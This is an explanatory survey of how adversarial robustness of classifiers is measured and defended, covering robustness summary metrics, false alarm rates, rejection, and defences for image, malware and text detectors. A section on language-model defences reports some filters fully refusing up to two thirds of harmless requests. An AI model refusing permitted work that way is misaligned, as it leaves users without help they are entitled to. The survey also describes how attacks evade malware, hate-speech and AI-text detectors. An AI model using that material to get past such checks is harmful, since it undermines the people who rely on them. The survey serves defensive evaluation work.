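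The weakest norm also depended on the budgets. In those tests it was ℓ2 for all four methods, but it was ℓ1 when the researchers reduced the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets and left the ℓ1 budget unchanged. A worst-case score is therefore only meaningful if each budget reflects what an attacker could do.

### Reducing a curve to one number

The most common summary of accuracy across attack strengths is the area under the curve. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) measures accuracy at seven attack budgets and calculates the area by joining the points with straight lines. Dividing the area by the width of the budget range gives the average robust accuracy over that range.

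This looks like a way to avoid choosing ε, but the tester still has to choose where the range ends. For the invented models P and Q, the averages are:

| Range of ε | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| 0 to 8 | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| 0 to 12 | 51.0% | 55.2% |

P has the higher average from 0 to 8, but Q is 12 points better against an attacker who can make changes of up to 8. Robust accuracy at ε = 8 already covers every smaller change, so there is no need to average over smaller limits. The average is useful when the attacker's limit is unknown, because it gives the expected robust accuracy if every limit in the range is equally likely. An operator with better information can use other weights. If the limit has an 80% chance of being 4 and a 20% chance of being 12, P's expected robust accuracy is 54.8% and Q's is 57.2%.

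The area also depends on clean accuracy, so Cinà and colleagues argue that it can't fairly compare models whose clean accuracy differs. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides the area by clean accuracy to remove this dependence. That isolates how quickly accuracy falls but brings back the problem with the retained share. Over budgets from 0 to 4, P would score 86% and Q 91%, although P labels more inputs correctly throughout. An operator choosing between two detectors needs correct answers, so for that choice the dependence on clean accuracy is an advantage.

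Half-distortion is another summary that separates robustness from clean accuracy. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, define it as the distortion that cuts a model's accuracy to half its initial value. They found that accuracy in their tests fell roughly exponentially:

$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda},$$

where $\eta(D)$ is accuracy at distortion $D$ and $\lambda$ is the rate of decline. When this formula fits, clean accuracy and half-distortion together describe the whole curve, so the summary loses very little. The fit was very good for the models they tested. It would be poor for P, whose accuracy halves at a budget of about 6.4. The formula would then predict about 25% at a budget of 12, but the table gives 10%.

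Maho and colleagues report separate half-distortions for attackers who can use gradients and attackers who can only submit queries, because the two measures can rank classifiers differently. AlexNet, an early image network, had a higher half-distortion than the newer SEResNeXt50 against gradient attacks (0.19 versus 0.12 brightness steps), but a much lower one against query-only attacks (2.17 versus 5.01).

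Optimising a summary measure can also steer research in a bad direction. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. A more one-sided vote gives a larger certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Researchers had often compared versions of this defence by their average radius, counting wrong answers as zero.

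Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that always gives the same label can achieve an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy copies of each input. They then trained a network to concentrate on easy images and discard hard ones. In one setting, its average radius was 0.760, higher than that of every earlier method they tested, including basic training with noise at 0.562. Compared with basic training, certified accuracy rose from 23.7% to 38.9% at a radius of 1, but fell from 57.6% to 54.8% at 0.25 and from 68.7% to 59.3% at zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on how large attackers' changes are. The researchers recommend choosing the radius of interest first, then looking for the model with the highest certified accuracy there.

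The DOI shares some of this weakness because it also ranks models by an average distance. Raising the distance from 10 to 12 on an image that is already hard to attack improves the index as much as raising it from 0 to 2 on a vulnerable one. If no real attacker can make a change larger than 5, only the second improvement matters. The index is a reasonable way to compare general-purpose defences when nobody knows who will attack them. An operator who knows roughly how large a change attackers can make should read the curve at that point.

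The curve slightly beyond that point also matters. Risse and colleagues warn that training against a single budget may move the classifier's errors just past it, which gives a good score at that budget and little protection beyond it. On two of their datasets, the curve changed slope at about the budget used in training, which could be a sign of this.

If one defence's accuracy curve is higher over the whole plausible range of attack strengths, the operator does not need to know the attacker's exact limit. Such comparisons can also require fewer queries. In one example from Scionis and colleagues, a candidate's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 queries per image was already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries could only lower the candidate's curve, so the tester could reject it without running the other 8,000 queries per image. A new kind of attack could still lower the established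 defence's curve and reverse the result.

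## How should false alarms and rejected inputs be counted?

Robust accuracy counts every error equally, whether a tester measures it at one attack budget or across a range of budgets. That suits a classifier that sorts photographs into categories, but in a spam filter or malware scanner, misses and false alarms do different amounts of damage.

Attackers also usually alter only harmful inputs that the detector would otherwise catch. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that someone whose hateful post already gets past a filter has no reason to alter it.

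Tests don't always reflect this. Chai and colleagues cite a hate-speech classifier whose accuracy fell from 91.8% to 13.1% when testers added look-alike letters and invisible characters to posts. Accuracy can fall that far only if the testers altered legitimate posts too, or if legitimate posts made up no more than about a fifth of the test set.

### One million inputs a day

Suppose a detector receives one million inputs a day, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are legitimate. A false alarm rate of 0.1% gives 990 false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% gives 9,900. If a person spends one minute checking each false alarm, the checks take 16.5 hours of work a day at the lower rate and 165 hours at the higher one.

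The table adds an attack that cuts the detection rate from 90% to 30%.

| | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 990 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Share of alarms that are correct, before the attack | 90% | 48% |
| Share of alarms that are correct, under attack | 75% | 23% |

The attack lets an extra 6,000 harmful inputs through each day, but accuracy falls by only 0.6 points and stays close to 99.0%, which is the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing.

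The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful inputs are. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, it is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Test sets often contain a far larger share of harmful inputs than real traffic does. If half the inputs were harmful, 99% of alarms would be correct at a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 48% in the example. These two rates do not depend on the share of harmful inputs, so a tester can measure them on a balanced test set and then calculate the daily numbers for real traffic.

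### Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate

A developer can raise the detection rate, with or without an attack, simply by lowering the threshold. The detector then looks more robust although it has not improved, and it raises more false alarms. To prevent this, testers choose an acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$, find the threshold $t_\alpha$ that produces it on unaltered legitimate inputs, and keep that threshold during the attack. If $s(x)$ is the detector's score for an input and $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the harmful test inputs, the detection rate under attack is

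$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x') > t_\alpha \text{ for every } x' \in A(h_i)\big].$$

This is robust accuracy on the harmful inputs alone.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 detectors of machine-written text at a fixed false-alarm rate. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human-written documents, then applied 11 simple alterations that require no knowledge of the detector. The table gives the 2024 detection rates for four of the detectors.

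| Detector | Unaltered | Look-alike letters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 9.3% | 96.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 37.7% | 43.5% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 59.3% | 67.5% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 66.2% | 61.0% |

The detectors' ranking by lowest score is the exact reverse of their ranking on unaltered text. All four had the same false alarm rate, so a more lenient threshold cannot explain the reversal.

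Even so, 5% is a high rate for many uses. It would mean 49,500 false alarms a day in the example above, and a false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating. Some detectors could not reach a low rate at any threshold that Dugan and colleagues tried, and ZeroGPT's rate never fell below 16.9%. The Android malware competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues entered set its 1% limit because blocking legitimate apps annoys users and disrupts their devices.

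The threshold is estimated from a sample of legitimate inputs. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to set it. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, the $n$ inputs in the sample are sorted from lowest to highest score, and the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 999 inputs and a target of 1%, this is the 990th score. On average over such samples, the false alarm rate on new inputs from the same source is then at most 1%.

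Any one sample can still give a poor threshold. Yun and colleagues tested this on their own detector, which flags altered images, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. When they set the threshold from 100 unaltered images, the rate on new images averaged 5.25%, but in about one trial in 20 it exceeded 8.3%. With 2,500 images, it rarely exceeded 5.8%. Confirming a very low rate takes more data. A tester who sees no false alarms among 1,000 legitimate inputs can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would still mean nearly 3,000 false alarms a day in the example.

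The legitimate inputs used to measure false alarms must also resemble those the classifier will receive in service. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs. It flagged 78.8% of pixelated photographs and 35.0% of noisy ones, although nobody had altered these to deceive the classifier. Setting a new threshold on photographs of each kind brought both rates back to about 5%.

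### A malware detector at three false alarm rates

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that its developers update regularly as new malware appears. AdvDA converts each program file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. The researchers updated it with 500 labelled files from one month, tested it on malware from the next, and repeated this for five months of 2024. They compared the original with eight defended versions, setting separate thresholds for false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

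They used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD works in feature space, changing the image directly with full knowledge of the network. MalGuise alters the program itself by rerouting some of its function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect. It chooses which calls to change using only the detector's confidence score. The table averages the results over the five months and three false alarm rates.

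| Version | Unaltered malware detected | PGD success (8 steps) | MalGuise success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Trained on older and recent files altered by PGD | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| Trained on recent malware altered by MalGuise | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Trained on older and recent malware altered by MalGuise | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

A tester who looked only at MalGuise's success rate would choose the last version, which misses more than two thirds of unaltered malware. An attacker could usually evade that version without using MalGuise.

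The success rates cover only malware that all nine versions detected before the attack. Li and colleagues chose this shared set because each version detects different files, and attacking different files would make the comparison unfair. But the shared set is small and contains the easiest malware to detect. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, all nine versions detected only 97 of the dataset's 1,613 malware samples for August.

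The detection rate under MalGuise is roughly the share of unaltered malware detected multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. This is about 61% with no defence, 66% after training on recent altered malware, and 30% after training on both older and recent altered malware. The first two estimates are probably too high, because those versions also detect less obvious malware, which may be easier to disguise, so the 5-point gap between them is uncertain. The version trained only on recent altered malware is very likely better than the one trained on both, since MalGuise would have to hide more than half of the malware the former detects to lower its rate to 30%.

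Li and colleagues suggest running two differently trained models and flagging a file if either model flags it. This makes evasion harder but can increase false alarms. If each model has a false alarm rate of 1%, the pair could have a rate of up to 2%, or 19,800 false alarms a day in the example. A fair comparison would require raising the two thresholds until the pair has the same false alarm rate as a single model.

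### Systems that may refuse to classify

Some systems can reject an input instead of labelling it, for example by sending it to a person. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a test input as a success only if the system labels the original correctly and, for every allowed alteration, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. In the notation used earlier, with ⊥ for a rejection,

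$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x') \in \{y_i, \bot\} \text{ for every } x' \in A(x_i)\big].$$

Rejecting an unaltered input is an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

Suppose a system labels 920 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, rejects 50 and mislabels 30. An attack can alter 220 of the 920 so that the system accepts and mislabels them. The other 700 count as successes, so robust accuracy with rejection is 70%. If the attack can also get 300 of those 700 rejected, only 400 images always receive the correct label, so ordinary robust accuracy is 40%.

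Which figure matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If a malware scanner holds a suspicious file for review, the attack has failed, but a car still has to act when its camera system refuses to classify a road sign. Reviews also take time, so testers should report how often the system rejects inputs. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) reports separate figures for false alarms, missed malware, successful attacks and rejected inputs.

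### What a robust rejection system implies

Tramèr proved a limit on how much easier it is to reject an altered input than to label it correctly. A system that has a certain robust accuracy with rejection at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and has at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2.

The new classifier runs the original system and uses its label if it gives one. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and uses the label the system gives that input.

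Suppose the original system succeeds on an image and an attacker then moves that image by at most ε/2. The search will find an image that the system accepts, because the system accepts the unaltered image, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and therefore within ε of the unaltered one. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the label must be correct.

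Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The classifier is usually impractical to run because it would have to search every image within ε/2 of its input, but building it requires no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit the robustness of current classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a rejection system that implies a classifier more robust than any existing one should arouse suspicion, even if nobody could run that classifier.

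Tramèr applied this check to 14 published defences. Many papers reported only error rates, so he estimated an upper limit on robust risk with rejection by adding three rates: unaltered inputs rejected, altered inputs missed, and unaltered inputs mislabelled. For one defence on small photographs, these were at most 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 4. The best ordinary classifier he knew of reached a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

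Twelve of the 14 defences implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Most of their developers had not tested them against adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke several of these defences. Certified results fit the theory closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 steps, and a system that could reject inputs had 37% at 8 steps.

A defence could be a real breakthrough even if it fails this check, and could still be weak if it passes. The proof also requires a true distance, which is the same in both directions, so it does not directly cover an attacker who can add features to an app but not remove them.

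### Scoring a classifier and a detector together

Yun and colleagues built a detector that works alongside an existing image classifier and rejects images that seem altered. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, and they found that attacks often cause unusually large changes at only a few of them. The detector learns from unaltered images how the layers normally relate to one another and flags images that do not fit that pattern. It also checks whether slightly transforming an image changes the classifier's answer more than usual.

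With a standard classifier and a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined system accepted and correctly labelled 88.7% of unaltered images. When PGD attacked only the classifier, with a budget of 8 steps, the system either rejected or correctly labelled 99.3% of the altered images. Together, these figures imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 88%. If that held against every attack, Tramèr's result would imply that a classifier could reach 88% robust accuracy at 4 steps, compared with 79% for the best classifier he listed.

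When Yun and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that tried to lower the detector's score as well as fool the classifier, the system withstood it on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had initially labelled correctly.

The detector helped more when combined with classifiers trained to resist attacks. Under an adaptive attack, one such classifier correctly labelled 55.88% of the altered images, and the detector flagged 73.03%. The combined system scored 83.08%, counting an image as a success if the classifier labelled it correctly or the detector flagged it.

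If the classifier's errors and the detector's misses were independent, the combined score would be higher:

$$0.5588 + (1 - 0.5588) \times 0.7303 = 0.8810.$$

This formula assumes that the detector flags 73.03% of the images that fool the classifier, the same share as for altered images in general. The detector raised the score by 27.20 points out of a possible 44.12, so it flagged only 61.7% of the images that fooled the classifier, compared with 82.0% of those the classifier got right. One likely reason is that the attack is designed to defeat the classifier and the detector at once, so an image that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

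The formula can also underestimate the combined score. For a classifier with 6.84% robust accuracy, the formula predicted 74.03%, but the measured score was 77.44%. Knowing only the two separate rates, testers can conclude that the combined score is at least the higher rate and at most their sum, capped at 100%. They therefore need to attack and score the whole system.

Yun and colleagues report the 83.08% without a false alarm rate, so the figure is hard to judge. Their combined score, unlike Tramèr's, does not require the system to accept the unaltered image, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. In their tests with the standard classifier, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 25% cut the system's accuracy on unaltered images from 88.7% to 71.7%.

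If a share $p$ of inputs is altered, the system's overall accuracy is $(1-p)C + pR$, where $C$ is its accuracy on unaltered inputs and $R$ is its combined score on altered ones. The table shows results for a single-step attack that ignores the detector.

| False alarm rate | 1% of inputs altered | 10% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
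| 10% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

When attacks are rare, the setting with the lowest false alarm rate gives the highest accuracy, even though it misses the most altered images. An operator who expects few attacks but would suffer badly from each one needs to weigh the errors by the harm they cause instead.

### Rejecting inputs when the classifier is unsure

A classifier can also reject the inputs it is least certain about, without a separate detector. This works only if it tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many forms of adversarial training and found that several raised robust accuracy but made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong. The classifier then makes fewer errors under attack, but more of those errors can get past the rejection rule because the classifier is confident about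 them.

Suppose classifier M labels 600 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and classifier N labels 550 correctly. Each then rejects the 300 images on which its confidence is lowest. If M's rejections include 100 of its 400 errors, 300 errors remain among the 700 images it accepts, or 43%. If N's rejections include 250 of its 450 errors, 200 remain, or 29%. N therefore makes fewer errors in service despite its lower robust accuracy. To compare such systems fairly, testers should let each reject the same share of inputs and count the errors among those it accepts.

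## What does each kind of defence improve, and what does it cost?

Developers can defend a classifier by training it on altered inputs, cleaning each input first, combining several models, leaving out features that attackers can easily change, or adding random noise in a way that permits a proof of robustness. Operators can also limit how often outsiders query it. Each of these defences has a drawback, usually lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, more false alarms or more computing time.

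### Training on adverse samples

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters, written θ, to lower its average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i).$$

The inner maximization is an attack, which developers usually approximate with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the inputs the attack finds.

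The two-value classifier from the PGD example can illustrate one training step. It labels the input (0.50, 0.50) correctly if the score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.2$ is positive. With a budget of 0.10, PGD found the altered input (0.40, 0.60), where the score is −0.20. A common loss for such a classifier is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. At this point, a small rise in the score lowers the loss by about 0.55 times as much. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step therefore adds 0.055 times each input value to its weight, and 0.055 to the constant:

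$$3 + 0.055 \times 0.40 = 3.022, \qquad -2 + 0.055 \times 0.60 = -1.967, \qquad -0.2 + 0.055 = -0.145.$$

The score at (0.40, 0.60) rises from −0.20 to −0.12. Training then repeats the attack, which finds the same point. After two more steps, the score there is positive, and the classifier now labels this input correctly under every change within the budget.

Moving the boundary can cause errors elsewhere. Suppose an input of the other class lies at (0.38, 0.50). The original classifier labels it correctly, with a score of −0.06, but after the three steps the score is 0.17 and the label is wrong. More training could fix that error, but no training could make the classifier robust on both inputs, because (0.44, 0.50) is within 0.10 of each and the classifier can give it only one label.

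Training against a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to every training step, so it needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The finished classifier runs as fast as before. One-step attacks need much less computation, but the network may become robust only to the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a one-step attack and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps labelled 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% of images under AutoAttack. A modified one-step method gave 79.81% on unaltered images and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The unmodified method had reached a robust accuracy of 61.58% at a budget of 4, so success at a small budget did not guarantee success at a larger one.

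Additional training images greatly improve both clean and robust accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, a kind of network that usually needs a lot of data. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% against PGD. When a diffusion model supplied 90% of the training images, clean accuracy rose to 94.4% and robust accuracy to 73.8%.

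A defended detector can raise more false alarms or, if the operator keeps the false alarm rate fixed, miss more harmful inputs, as in the malware tests by Li and colleagues. The defence also protects mostly against alterations like those used in training.

### Cleaning inputs before classification

A cleaning step tries to undo an attacker's changes before the classifier receives the input, for example by correcting spelling or replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones. Developers can add it to an existing classifier without retraining, and it can remove a whole class of attacks if the cleaning is exact. Chai and colleagues note that such methods work well on altered letters but poorly on common synonyms and rephrased sentences, which contain nothing obviously abnormal to correct.

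Cleaning also changes some legitimate inputs. A step that converts every Cyrillic "а" to a Latin one would corrupt Russian messages, which could cause false alarms or hide real spam. The computation required ranges from almost none for a letter table to a full language-model run for every message. Attackers can also design their changes to survive the cleaning, as they have done against diffusion-based purification of images.

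### Combining several models

If several models vote, an attacker has to fool a majority of them. Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of altered messages. If their misses are independent, the vote misses only 10.4%, but if they all miss the same messages, it still misses 20%.

Real models often share weaknesses. Chai and colleagues cite an experiment in which samples designed to fool one text classifier also fooled two others with different designs, 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. Flagging an input only when most models flag it usually catches fewer attacks than flagging it when any model does, but it also raises fewer false alarms. The amount of computation grows with the number of models.

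Chai and colleagues combined this approach with paraphrasing to detect harmful posts. A language model writes several paraphrases of a post, five detectors score the original and every paraphrase, and the system averages the scores. A paraphrase should keep the post's meaning but change the wording that caused a detector to misclassify it. The table gives the share of altered posts that each defence misclassified in a test on tweets that journalists had labelled as rumours or not.

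| Defence | Altered letters | Rephrasing | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one BERT detector) | 56.9% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Random synonyms | 47.3% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19.4% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Paraphrasing, one detector | 16.0% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Choosing the most certain of five detectors | 17.1% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
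| Paraphrasing, five detectors | 12.1% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Adversarial training alone helped surprisingly little, while paraphrasing and using several detectors helped a lot. The researchers' complete system combines all three and learns how much weight to give each prediction. Its accuracy was 82.9% against an attack absent from its training data. Keeping only one of the five detectors reduced this to between 63.9% and 69.2%, depending on the detector, whereas removing adversarial training reduced it to 79.3%.

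The researchers also gave the rival methods five detectors and several versions of each post. One rival then reached 82.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from using multiple detectors and versions, not from the new system's refinements.

All four attacks were existing general-purpose methods, so an attack designed to survive paraphrasing might do better. The attack success rates also do not measure how many harmless posts each defence would flag. The system takes a lot of computation, since with ten paraphrases and five detectors, each post requires 55 classifications in addition to running the language model.

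### Limiting the features

Attackers cannot exploit a feature that the classifier does not use. Developers can therefore remove features that are easy to change, or limit how those features affect the score. In the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, for example, the simulated spammer added words with "legitimate" weights. If a filter allows no such weights, adding words can never lower a message's spam score. But the filter can then no longer count any word as evidence that a message is legitimate, so it will probably raise more false alarms or miss more spam. This defence takes very little computation.

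*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) tested this on code2vec, a network that suggests a name for a piece of code. The attack could rename one variable or add one unused variable, neither of which affects what the program does. In one example, renaming the variable "array" to "ttypes" changed the suggestion from "sort" to "contains".

The table compares several defences. F1 combines precision (how much of what the model predicts is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it predicts). The undefended model scores 100 because the test used only code that it had named correctly. The other columns give the share of initially correct predictions that stayed correct.

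| Defence | F1 without attack | Survived renaming | Survived an added variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Hide variable names after training | 80.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Train without variable names | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Hide the most out-of-place name | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary training, then one round on altered code | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
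| Use only the 10,000 most common names | 92.7 | 6.6% | 31.1% |

Removing variable names gives complete protection against both attacks, and training the model without them from the start halves the loss of accuracy. The model would still be vulnerable to attacks that change other parts of the code. The last two defences reduce accuracy and add little protection.

The filter that hides the most out-of-place name looks like the best compromise, since it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 2 points and needs no retraining. But Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the model and not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for a name that fits in with the others. The 68.8% for adversarial training does not depend on keeping the defence secret, although training took about three times as long. These results predate current code models, so the general pattern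 is more likely to hold for newer models than the exact numbers are.

### Certified methods

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives almost any classifier a provable guarantee of robustness to small changes in the input. Such a change barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the underlying classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies correctly. An attacker then moves the input by an ℓ2 distance $r$. For a given $p$, the most vulnerable classifier is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. That boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the input, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the reverse calculation. After the move, the share of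 correct votes is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is more than half whenever

$$r < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Therefore, no change shorter than $R$ can alter the answer, whatever the underlying classifier. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius $R$ is 0.64 if 90% of the votes are correct and 1.16 if 99% are.

The true value of $p$ is unknown, so the program estimates a lower limit from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. With 10,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius is 1.60. The larger radius takes ten times as much computing for every input, both in testing and in use. If the vote is too close, the system has to abstain, and someone must decide what happens to the input.

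More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of correct votes, but it makes inputs harder to recognise, which can lower clean accuracy.

The guarantee also covers only the chosen distance measure. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, larger than all the radii above. For text, developers can use random synonyms or masked words instead of numerical noise, but a guarantee against a few replaced words does not cover a rewritten sentence.

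### Limits on queries

Many attackers learn by submitting an input, seeing the verdict and trying again. An operator can slow them down by capping submissions, hiding confidence scores or blocking accounts that send many similar inputs. In the earlier example, where each attempt had a 10% chance of getting past a randomised detector, a cap of 3 attempts instead of 20 reduces the attacker's chance of success from 88% to 27%.

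Query limits leave the classifier unchanged, so its clean accuracy and false alarm rate stay the same, and they need little extra computing. They inconvenience legitimate users who send a lot of inputs. Attackers can also get around them by spreading queries over many accounts. If an attack needs 2,000 queries and each account gets 100 a day, 20 accounts can finish it in a day.

Query limits do nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier. They partly protect against an attacker who trains an imitation on the classifier's answers and attacks the imitation instead, which Yefet and colleagues consider realistic. A test with unlimited access will show no benefit from this defence, so the threat model has to include the limit.

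### Side effects in language models

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of 11 defences on six open language models. The defences are meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. The table shows results for four of them on one model, Mistral-7B.

| Defence | Harmful requests not refused | Ordinary harmless requests fully refused | Maths accuracy | Law accuracy |
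|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 24% |
| PPL, a rule-based filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 24% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 23% |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 9% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 24% |

Self-Defend blocked nearly all harmful requests, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless ones and ruined the model's performance on maths. LlamaGuard rarely refused ordinary requests but badly reduced accuracy on law questions. SmoothLLM's main drawback was the extra computing it needed. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, it increased response time and energy use by more than 400%.

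The rule-based filter PPL fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary harmless requests on all six models, and it reduced the share of harmful requests that got through by at most 3.5 points. These results make it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that such filters are the safest default for general-purpose assistants because they preserve task accuracy and take little compute. Exam-style questions did not reveal the refusals of harmless requests, so an operator should also test a defence on the requests that users really send.

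This test used harmful requests that had not been altered to get past a defence. The first column therefore measures basic detection and may undervalue defences such as SmoothLLM that target altered requests.

### How much clean accuracy do robust models give up?

Papers on robust image classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely how accurate an undefended model would have been. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel compared 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard with several undefended models, subtracting the undefended model's clean accuracy from each robust model's. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

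| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

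CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories. The last column covers only the 41, 9, 10 and 30 models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of exactly the same architecture.

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy the defence itself loses, because the best undefended models often have newer or larger designs. It is still approximate, since the undefended figures come from different papers and software projects with different training methods. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original training recipes even where improved ones exist, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The gap to the best undefended model is more relevant to an operator who can choose any model.

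On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust ℓ∞ models average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% for the best undefended model. The gap is under 6 points, but it means the robust models make about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap among the 98 models, at 4.27 points.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and undefended models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average robust model from 2019 trailed the best undefended model of its day by 25 points, and the average one from 2024 trailed by just under 14.

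### The best current scores

On CIFAR-10, the highest robust accuracy so far at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps appears to be 74.97%. Wu and colleagues reported it in 2025, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was still a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training used 300 million extra synthetic images.

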